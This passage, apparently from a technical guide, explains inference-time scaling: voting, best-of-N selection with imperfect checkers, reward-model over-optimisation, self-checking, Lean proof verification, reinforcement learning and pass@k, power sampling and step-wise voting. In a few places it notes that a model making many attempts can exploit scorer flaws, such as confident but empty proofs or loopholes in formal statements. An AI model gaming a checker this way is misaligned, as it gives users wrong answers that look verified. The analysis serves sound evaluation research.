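Voting on the conclusion does not help when the task is to prove a given theorem. Every attempt ends with the same conclusion, so the vote would be unanimous even if every proof had a gap. Someone or something has to check the arguments themselves.

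Essays and conversations may have many good responses, with no reason to prefer the most common one. Chen and colleagues limited their study to questions with a small set of possible answers and left open how to handle these other tasks. A user can still take a majority vote on a specific question within a longer text, such as whether a contract allows early termination, as long as the possible answers are clear enough to count.

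## Choosing among attempts with an imperfect checker

Counting matching answers usually doesn't work for choosing among twenty different programs for the same task, so a checker has to judge each program separately. A perfect checker would find a correct program whenever there was one. Most checkers accept some wrong attempts and reject some correct ones.

The standard procedure is *best-of-N*:

1. Make N independent attempts.
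2. Have the checker give each attempt a score.
3. Return the attempt with the highest score.

If the checker only accepts or rejects, as a test suite does, the user can stop at the first accepted attempt.

Rejecting correct attempts mainly costs money. If a checker never accepts a wrong attempt but rejects half of the correct ones, the user needs about twice as many attempts. Accepting a wrong attempt is worse, because the user then receives a wrong answer that appears to have been checked.

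### Checkers from strongest to weakest

| Checker | What it examines | How a wrong attempt can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | Every step of a formal proof | The formal statement differs from the intended theorem |
| Test suite | A program's results on chosen inputs | The program fails only on other inputs |
| Model trained to score steps | Each line of the working | A false step looks plausible |
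| Model trained to score whole solutions | The working and final answer together | The solution resembles correct ones |
| The model that made the attempts | Its own working and answer | The model makes the same mistake again when it checks |

The order is only a rough guide. A test suite with three easy cases may let through more errors than a well-trained scoring model.

### How often an accepted attempt is correct

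Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and a checker accepts every correct attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 100 are correct, and the checker accepts them all. It also accepts about 45 of the 900 wrong ones. About 69% of the accepted attempts (100 of 145) are therefore correct.

If the success rate is 1%, only 10 of the 1,000 attempts are correct, while the checker accepts about 50 of the 990 wrong ones. An accepted attempt is then correct only 17% of the time, although the checker is just as good as before. In general, if p is the success rate and f is the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts, the share of accepted attempts that are correct is

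p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Success rate p | Checker accepts 5% of wrong attempts | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so making more attempts does not make the first accepted one more likely to be correct. At a success rate of 1% and an f of 5%, fifty attempts give a 95% chance that the checker accepts at least one, but the first one it accepts is wrong 83% of the time. For 95% of accepted attempts to be correct on this problem, the checker could accept only about one in every 1,900 wrong attempts.

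Checking the same attempt twice helps if the checker's errors are random. If two independent checks each accept 5% of wrong attempts, only 0.25% of wrong attempts would pass both, which would raise the share of accepted attempts that are correct from 17% to 80%. Rerunning a test suite doesn't help, because it gives the same result each time, and a model used as a checker may overlook the same mistake repeatedly.

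If the answers are short, the user can also choose the most common answer among the accepted attempts. In the example with 1,000 attempts, 10 accepted attempts give the correct answer and about 50 give wrong answers. The correct answer is the most common if no single wrong answer appears more than nine times among those 50.

### Why a weak model may never catch up

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this problem in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, also known as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, using two benchmarks of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The original test cases served as the checker, and the much larger hidden test sets in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ determined whether an accepted program was correct. Most models made at least 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem and 50 at each MBPP problem.

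Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. One program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs.

This limits what retries can achieve. Suppose 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, while a strong model gets 90% right on a single attempt. The weak model can't catch up, however many attempts it makes. Stroebl and colleagues found several models in this position relative to GPT-4o, then a leading model.

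The effect came largely from problems with poor tests, so a weaker model could still catch up where the tests are thorough. People wrote the tests in the experiment, but in practice a model often has to write them. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that model-written tests would widen the gap between weak and strong models, though they did not check this.

Their result also affects how to read some of the successes described earlier. Brown and colleagues' cheap model overtook the best system of 2024 on software faults, and a 9-billion-parameter model with 32 attempts overtook GLM-5.2 on command-line tasks. In both cases, the benchmark's tests selected the successful attempt and also judged whether it was correct. A wrong program that passed those tests would have counted as a success, so the experiments could not measure how often this happened.

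### When more attempts make things worse

On a single problem, an accepted attempt is equally likely to be correct whether it comes first or fiftieth. Across many problems, however, attempts accepted later are less likely to be correct, because mostly hard problems remain once the easy ones are solved.

Suppose a model has a 50% success rate on half of the problems and 1% on the other half, and the checker again accepts 5% of wrong attempts. The user stops at the first accepted attempt or, if there is none, gives up after a fixed number and returns nothing:

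| Maximum attempts per problem | Correct answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 3.7% | 21.8 |
| 4 | 47.0% | 11.3% | 35.7 |
| 20 | 53.6% | 31.8% | 21.8 |
| No limit | 56.0% | 44.0% | 12.0 |

The last column assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. Under that assumption, four attempts are best, and twenty are no better than one. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, two attempts are best.

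Stroebl and colleagues did the same calculation with real attempts by Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models on HumanEval. A correct program earned one point, and the penalty for a wrong one that passed the tests ranged from zero to eight points. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though the calculation included no penalty for making more attempts. When the penalty for wrong programs was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all. The harm from extra attempts grew much faster for some models than for others, and the researchers found no clear reason for this.

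It therefore makes sense for a user to set the maximum number of attempts according to how much harm a wrong answer would do. A bug in a throwaway script does little harm, but one in a payment system may cost far more money than the code would ever have saved. An attempt that passes only after many failures also deserves a closer look than one that passes on the first try.

### Why the highest score can be misleading

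When best-of-N selects by numerical score, each score reflects both the quality of the attempt and the scorer's error, so the highest of many scores is likely to include a large error in that attempt's favour. Generating more attempts also makes it more likely that one of them scores well because of a weakness in the scorer.

For example, suppose 30% of attempts are correct. The scorer ranks them above nearly all wrong ones, but one wrong attempt in a hundred has a feature, such as a confident but empty proof, that earns it the top score. Best-of-N returns a correct answer only if at least one attempt is correct and none has that feature:

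| Attempts, N | Chance that best-of-N returns a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

The scorer is excellent for choosing among ten attempts and almost useless for choosing among a thousand. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human ratings for every answer would have been too expensive, so they used one large scoring model as the standard of true quality. They trained smaller scorers to imitate it, let these choose the best of N answers, and checked what the large model thought of the choice. True quality first rose and then fell as N grew, although the small scorer's own ratings kept rising. The gain in true quality followed the formula

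gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the output from the model's usual answers, and α and β are constants that depend on the scorer. The gain is largest when d is α/(2β). Because d grows very slowly with N, the gain can also decline slowly after that point. Reaching a d of 1 takes about 6 attempts, reaching 2 takes about 150, and reaching 3 takes about 22,000. If the gain peaks at a d of 2, it would take about 24 million attempts for the result to be no better than a single attempt. In the invented example above, the decline is much faster because a single flawed attempt always outscores every correct one.

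A user can detect over-optimisation by running best-of-N on problems with known answers and increasing N until accuracy stops improving. The scorer's ratings aren't enough to detect it, because the highest rating almost always rises with more attempts.

### Models trained to score solutions

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021) introduced both GSM8K, the school mathematics test mentioned earlier, and a trained scorer for it. Cobbe and colleagues had a version of GPT-3 make 100 attempts at each training problem, labelled each attempt by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model to predict that label. For a new problem, the first model made 100 attempts and the second chose one. A 6-billion-parameter model used this way did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model making a single attempt.

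They also found that accuracy rose up to about 400 attempts per problem and then fell. They attributed this over-optimisation to solutions that fooled the scorer. Taking a vote among several of the highest-scoring attempts worked better than trusting the top one. With 100 attempts, voting worked best among the top three to five.

A label based on the final answer treats a lucky guess as a good solution, and it doesn't show where a wrong solution went wrong. Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, therefore had people label about 800,000 individual steps in solutions to competition problems. They trained a scorer to estimate the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to get a score for the whole solution. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%, but if one of them drops to 20%, the score falls to 17%. (A solution with thirty steps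 at 98% scores only 55%, so multiplying also favours short solutions.)

They tested three ways to choose among 1,860 attempts at each of 500 problems from the MATH test:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% |
| Scorer trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| Scorer trained on steps | 78.2% |

The two scorers were trained on different data, which may explain part of the difference between them. The step scorer beat a plain vote by 8.6 points, a modest gain for a method that needed 800,000 human labels. Current reasoning models solve nearly all problems of this kind on one attempt, so these results are now useful mainly for comparing the methods.

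Bay and Yearick point out that the gain from best-of-N depends on how well the scorer ranks answers. Real scorers usually fall between a majority vote and a perfect checker. For the small Llama model described earlier, that range is 45% to 88% of the problems solved.

### A model that checks its own attempts

Training a separate scorer takes labelled examples. It takes less work to show the model its own attempts and ask which are correct. This can work because some answers are much easier to check than to find. For instance, solving an equation may take a page of algebra, while substituting the solution back in takes one line. The method works less well where checking needs the same knowledge as answering, as with the date of a historical event.

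Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro make many attempts at each question and check each attempt repeatedly. This simple method raised its scores above those of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on several mathematics and reasoning tests. The model also checked its work more accurately as the number of attempts grew, perhaps because a larger pool contains more clearly written correct solutions.

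The checks became more accurate when the model compared attempts with each other, since the point where two solutions disagree often shows where one went wrong. Rewriting each solution in a more formal style before checking it also helped, because free-flowing reasoning is useful for finding an answer but hard to verify. Without this help, the leading models of the time were surprisingly poor at spotting errors.

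Both models in that comparison date from 2024. Current reasoning models already check much of their work within a single attempt, so a separate round of checks may add less. Separate checks should still help most when the checker has information the original attempt lacked, such as the result of a calculation, a source document or a competing solution.

### Correct clicks that selection missed

An agent that operates a computer has to work out where on the screen to click. *ScaleDiag* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, November 2026) tested how much extra attempts help with this. Each model received a screenshot and an instruction, and a click counted as correct if it landed inside the right button or other element. Four models attempted 500 items from each of five tests, once with greedy decoding and eight times at a temperature of 0.7.

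Clicks are hard to count as votes because two correct clicks rarely land on exactly the same point. The researchers instead chose the click with the smallest total distance to the other seven, which favours the largest cluster.

Picking a correct click whenever there was one would have raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points over greedy decoding, depending on the model. Choosing by distance changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points, so it achieved almost none of the possible gain. When greedy decoding missed an item but another attempt got it right, often only one or two of the eight clicks were correct. The other clicks can then form a larger cluster around the wrong element, and the method chooses one of those.

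Qwen3.5-4B had both correct and wrong clicks on 32.6% of items, while MAI-UI-8B, a model built for computer interfaces, had both on only 9.2%. Extra attempts could therefore help MAI-UI-8B much less, even with a perfect checker.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models need a checker, though they did not test one. Even an imperfect checker could help. Suppose exactly one of eight clicks is correct, and a checker always accepts it but also has a 5% chance of accepting each wrong click. Picking at random among the accepted clicks would be right about 84% of the time, compared with 12.5% among all eight. A checker could zoom in on each click and judge whether the element there fits the instruction, but this may be almost as hard for small models as choosing where to click.

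### What a proof assistant settles

Proof assistants are the strongest checkers in wide use. OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematical manuscripts, described earlier, shows how much they can settle and what they leave open.

About 45% of the papers came with code for the proof assistant Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to add more formal proofs as they became available. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the notes accompanying the papers included a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

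Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI posted the papers on October 6 and withdrew three of them the next day because of one such issue, a sign error. The error broke the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had come with Lean code. A complete formal proof would have exposed the mistake, because Lean rejects a proof if any step does not follow.

Three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code were withdrawn, which is less than 1%. The rest may still contain errors, because those withdrawals reflect only what someone found within a day, and the papers may take specialists months to read. The case also shows how errors can spread when a model builds one result on another. Three papers that seem to support a theory provide much less evidence if they all depend on the same unchecked step.

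Lean code proves something only if Lean accepts it, and someone should confirm this independently, which can be difficult for a large proof. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's own computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug that could have let it accept an invalid proof, so its false-acceptance rate is very low but not zero.

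Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement in the code, but not that the statement matches what the author meant. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses a type of number that includes zero, which makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and someone will eventually notice the failure. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally requires n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number qualifies, so the theorem is trivially true and Lean would accept a one-line proof. A model that makes thousands of attempts is likely to find such a loophole if there is one, just as it may find a flaw in a trained scorer.

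Sometimes the Lean statement is accurate but covers less than the paper does. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that had Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. Xena suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formal proofs were finished. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary within the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only that the paper "has a Lean proof" could easily conclude that Lean had confirmed the whole conjecture.

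An earlier, much smaller release avoided this problem. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model formalised the argument for each of its ten results in Lean. Finding all ten solutions had cost only about $2,000 in tokens.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually check a formal statement quickly, but not when the theorem involves ideas that Lean's standard library lacks. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, currently depends on more than 10,000 lines of additional definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

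In that case, Xena argues, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. The classification lists very specific groups, and an error in defining one of them would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. This reasoning is weaker when a wrong definition could make a theorem easier to prove. For most of the papers in OpenAI's release, nobody had yet systematically checked whether the formal statements matched the written ones, although Xena saw no reason to expect mismatches.

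## Raising the success rate of a single attempt

Voting and checking choose among a model's existing attempts and don't change p, the success rate of each attempt. Other methods can raise p itself. A model can work longer before it answers, its developers can train it to favour the kinds of reasoning that succeed, or a program can split a task into small steps and settle each one by vote.

### Working longer before answering

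A problem from AIME 2025 asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y, both between −100 and 100, satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so a pair is a solution if either factor is zero. The first factor gives 67 pairs and the second gives 51, which add up to 118, but both lists include x = 0, y = 0, so the answer is 117. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how two versions of a small model handled this problem. Qwen3-4B-Base, a *base model* that had learned only to continue text, missed the overlap. After further training in mathematics, the same model checked for an overlap and got the right answer.

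Reasoning models use longer working in this way. They try an approach, check it and go back if something is wrong, so one attempt can contain several tries. On 120 AIME problems, the trained version had a success rate of 19.3%, compared with 10.0% for the base model. Its answers averaged 6,504 tokens, twice the base model's 3,248, and used "Wait", which often introduces a check, about 5.7 times each, up from 0.3. Inserting such words into the base model's text by fixed rules did not have the same benefit, so the word alone doesn't explain the gain. Better reasoning also doesn't always take much more text. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 78.5%, while its average answer grew from 600 to only 671 tokens.

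More checking can also do harm, because a model may talk itself out of a correct answer. Suppose that each review corrects a wrong answer 30% of the time and spoils a right one 5% of the time. A success rate of p then becomes 0.95p + 0.3(1 − p) after one review:

| Success rate before any review | After one review | After three reviews | After very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 68% | 86% |
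| 60% | 69% | 79% | 86% |
| 95% | 92% | 88% | 86% |

Repeated reviews of this quality move the success rate toward 0.3/(0.3 + 0.05), or about 86%, so they help on hard problems, where the rate starts lower, and hurt on easy ones, where it starts higher. If a review spoiled only 1% of right answers, that level would be 97%. The benefit of longer working therefore depends on how well the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even large models can fail to correct wrong reasoning without reliable outside feedback, such as a test result.

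Too little reasoning can greatly reduce accuracy. Mo and colleagues interrupted a small reasoning model and found that it was right about half the time when its answer first seemed stable, but 91% of the time when it finished. Beyond some point, extra tokens stop helping. On easy questions collected by Kelly and colleagues, higher effort made GPT-6.2 Astra much more consistent but did not help Gemini 4 Neon.

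Unusually long reasoning can be a sign of error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-4.1-mini on single moves in a puzzle. About 0.1% of its shorter answers were wrong, compared with about 10% of those over about 700 tokens. The length may not have caused these errors, since a model also tends to write more once its reasoning has gone wrong. The right amount of reasoning effort depends on the task, so it is worth testing several levels on problems with known answers and choosing the lowest one with close to the best accuracy.

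### How training shifts probability towards success

Developers teach models to reason largely through *reinforcement learning* on problems whose answers a program can check. A common version, GRPO, repeats three steps:

1. The model makes a group of attempts, often 8 or 16, at the same problem.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software makes the tokens of attempts with above-average rewards more probable and those of the other attempts less probable.

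The size of each adjustment depends on (reward − group average) / standard deviation. If a share p of the group is correct, this equals √((1 − p)/p) for a correct attempt and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. When two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. When seven are correct, each correct one gets 0.38, so a correct attempt has more effect when correct attempts are rarer. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are the same, so the model can't learn from comparing them.

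This process can also make a model's written reasoning longer. If long attempts are correct more often than short ones, they earn above-average rewards more often, and the model learns to write more. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, suggest that this tendency may be the cause of "overthinking" on simple problems.

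Training changes few of a model's token choices. Zhang and colleagues ran their base model and its trained version side by side. They used the trained model's choice at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' top choices for the next token differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. This mixture succeeded on 18.4% of attempts, recovering about 90% of the gain from training. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. As in the coat example, one early token can change the rest of the output.

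### Whether training lets a model solve new problems

In *large-k* comparisons, researchers give a base model and its trained version hundreds of attempts per problem and count the problems each solves at least once. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models were better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test of mathematics and science, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

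An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a success rate of 20% on half of the problems and 2% on the other half. Training raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to 0.1%:

| Attempts per problem | Coverage of the base model | Coverage of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 55% |

The trained model is almost four times as good when the user makes one attempt, but much worse when the user can make a hundred and check them all. Yue and colleagues saw the same trade-off within a single training run, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that a trained model could. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ones.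 *Distillation*, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did increase coverage for any number of attempts.

Wen and colleagues objected that pass@k gives a base model credit for lucky guesses. They counted an attempt as successful only if both its working and its final answer were correct, and used a model with 8 billion parameters to judge the working. By this measure, the trained version of Qwen2.5-32B outperformed the base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and it had none on Minerva.

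Lucky guesses are a problem on AIME, but they can't explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. They also read the base model's reasoning for the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. That sample is small and the problems are easy. Wen and colleagues covered harder problems but relied on a judge that makes mistakes.

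A model can also learn to solve new problems while its total coverage falls. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that models gained some problems through training but lost more. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, p is probably high enough that at least one of 256 attempts will almost certainly succeed. More training on that problem can then barely improve pass@256, but it can make the model's attempts less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

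When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. They gave correct attempts a reward of +1 and failed attempts −1, so a failed attempt could still make the model less likely to repeat the same mistake.

**Longer and broader training.** Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that most experiments stop too early. According to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, the 2025 study ProRL reported that prolonged training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. But in *BroRL* (2025), which started from a model that had already had 3,000 steps of such training, continuing the same way brought small gains at first, then stagnation and decline. Making more attempts at each problem during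 training brought further improvement, probably because a larger group of attempts is more likely to contain a rare success.

Abdulsalam and colleagues built an artificial task in which they could see exactly what a model had learned. They trained a small model from scratch to simplify strings of letters one rule at a time, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and then "bc" with "a". The harder problems took too many steps to fit in the 256 tokens allowed, so solving them required a shortcut, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". With 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 17.5% of these problems, and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved even the hardest kinds within 16 attempts. During training, it first got better at single steps, then began combining them into valid shortcuts. Training the model to imitate successful attempts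 worked less well, because it also learned to copy any invalid steps they contained. The researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B on logic circuits.

As of late 2026, the evidence is still mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong with greedy decoding before training but got right after it. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, so training had mainly made existing solutions more likely. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) studied tasks that require combining operations. Reinforcement learning gave a lead of 2.1 points at 64 attempts, but no detectable lead at 512. When the starting model had seen only single operations, reinforcement learning did not teach it to combine them.

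The opposite result comes mostly from less familiar kinds of work. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model with 27 billion parameters to write formal descriptions of what a program should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained version solved 96.3% and its starting model solved 85.7%. The trained version solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, on tasks including a navigation game, programming over several turns and command-line work. Outside help can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit, followed by reinforcement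 learning, and improved both pass@1 and pass@256.

The evidence suggests that the usual reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly makes existing solutions more likely, while other tasks and training methods can add new ones. The claim that reinforcement learning can never extend what a model solves is therefore too strong. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes that new solutions can appear because a model may have all the skills a solution needs without ever combining them, and training can teach it the combination.

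Sampling may not be able to settle part of the dispute. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of 0.1%, so a solution that seems new after training may only have been extremely rare before. The difference matters little to someone who wants one correct answer, because training that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 50% is very useful either way. The loss of coverage matters mainly to someone who has a good checker and can run hundreds of attempts. Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to the largest current models.

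### Sharpening the distribution without training

If training mainly makes good solutions more likely, a different way of sampling might do the same. Karan and Du tested this with *power sampling*, which is meant to draw each whole text with a probability proportional to P^α, where P is the probability the model gives that text. They set α to 4, so a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

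Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it sharpens the distribution for each token without accounting for what comes next. In the earlier example, where greedy decoding missed the most probable text, the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has two continuations with probability 0.5 each, and B has one with probability 0.9 and one with 0.1. The most probable text starts with B and has a probability of 0.36. At a temperature of 0.25, its probability falls to 0.16 because the model starts with A more often. With power sampling, it rises to 0.51.

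Nobody can compute P^α for every possible text, so the method approximates it. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything from there. It always accepts the new version if that version is more probable under the power distribution, after correcting for how likely the model is to produce each version. Otherwise, it accepts the new version only some of the time. It repeats this process ten times before moving on to the next block. On MATH-500, the method used about nine times as many tokens as an ordinary attempt.

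| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, although the programming comparison favours power sampling because the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. Much of the improvement came from a low temperature alone, which accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained in the first row. Power sampling also keeps the attempts varied. On MATH-500, its coverage with many attempts matched the base model's, while the trained model's levelled off.

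Power sampling has done less well on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised the scores of three base models on MATH-500 by 2 to 4 points over ordinary sampling, but gave no consistent gain on AIME. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 16.7% on AIME 2024 with power sampling, 20.0% with ordinary sampling and 26.7% after reinforcement learning. For the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base, the share of AIME responses that ended without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. Sharpening helps only if the texts to which a model assigns higher probability are also more often correct, and this may not hold for problems the model usually gets wrong.

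Another possible cause is that the algorithm doesn't search long answers well enough. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the algorithm chooses at random where to rewrite, so it wastes much of its computation where the next token is almost certain. The paper's version concentrates on points where the model is unsure.

### Voting on every step

Voting on final answers helps little on a very long task, because hardly any attempt gets every step right. If each of a million steps is correct 99% of the time, the chance of getting them all right is practically zero. Meyerson and colleagues built MAKER, which instead votes on each step before moving to the next.

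For each step, MAKER asks the model repeatedly until one answer leads every other by m votes. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability q and always makes the same mistake otherwise, which is the worst case for a vote. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer m ahead contains some number w of wrong votes and w + m right ones, so its probability is

q^(w+m) × (1 − q)^w

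Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − q)^(w+m) × q^w. The first sequence is (q/(1 − q))^m times as probable as the second, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has a partner like this, so the right answer is also (q/(1 − q))^m times as likely to win overall. Its chance of winning is therefore

1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^m)

For a task with s steps, all of them are right with this probability raised to the power s. With q = 99% and a million steps:

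| Required lead, m | Chance that a step is wrong | Chance that all steps are right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | almost 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Each additional vote of required lead makes errors 99 times rarer, so even a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. But the lead needed depends heavily on q. At q = 60%, the same million steps would need a lead of 46 and about 230 votes per step. Below 50%, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

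The steps also have to be small, because two attempts at a long piece of work rarely match exactly and so rarely count as votes for the same answer. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, at q = 99%, voting on 100-step pieces costs about 2.7 times as much as voting on single steps, and voting on 1,000-step pieces costs about 23,000 times as much.

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading reasoning models of 2025 had usually solved the puzzle only with up to five or six disks. MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special reasoning training, and required a lead of three votes. Each request contained a winning strategy, the current position and the previous move,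 and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. It completed the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

The researchers acknowledge that a short program can solve the same puzzle instantly. They wanted to test whether a model could carry out a known plan without mistakes, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it could find the plan. The experiment also relied on errors being mostly random. When the researchers ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting.

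**Limits of voting on each step.** Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces must swap places. With 12 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 168 moves, but o4-mini got some of them wrong more than half the time. If q is 40% on one move, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it less than 2% of the time. The whole task can't succeed more often than its worst step. Voting on single moves failed beyond 11 pieces a side.

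The LEAD system gives the model more context when the first votes on a move disagree. It has the model write out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before, and counts votes from these longer sequences. A bad move may lead to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With this change, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 pieces a side. LEAD still accepts a wrong move if all the first votes agree on it. Different moves were hard for different models, so a mixture of models might help.

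Splitting a task in this way works best when someone can define the steps in advance, a short description can hold everything the next step needs, and software can check whether two answers are the same. Applying a fixed set of rules to thousands of invoices could meet these conditions. Designing a program or finding a new proof usually doesn't, because the hardest part is deciding what the steps should be, and several choices may be good. Meyerson and colleagues have had some early success multiplying large numbers with models that also vote on how to divide the problem, but they leave open which important tasks can't be split.

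### Products that make several attempts and return one answer

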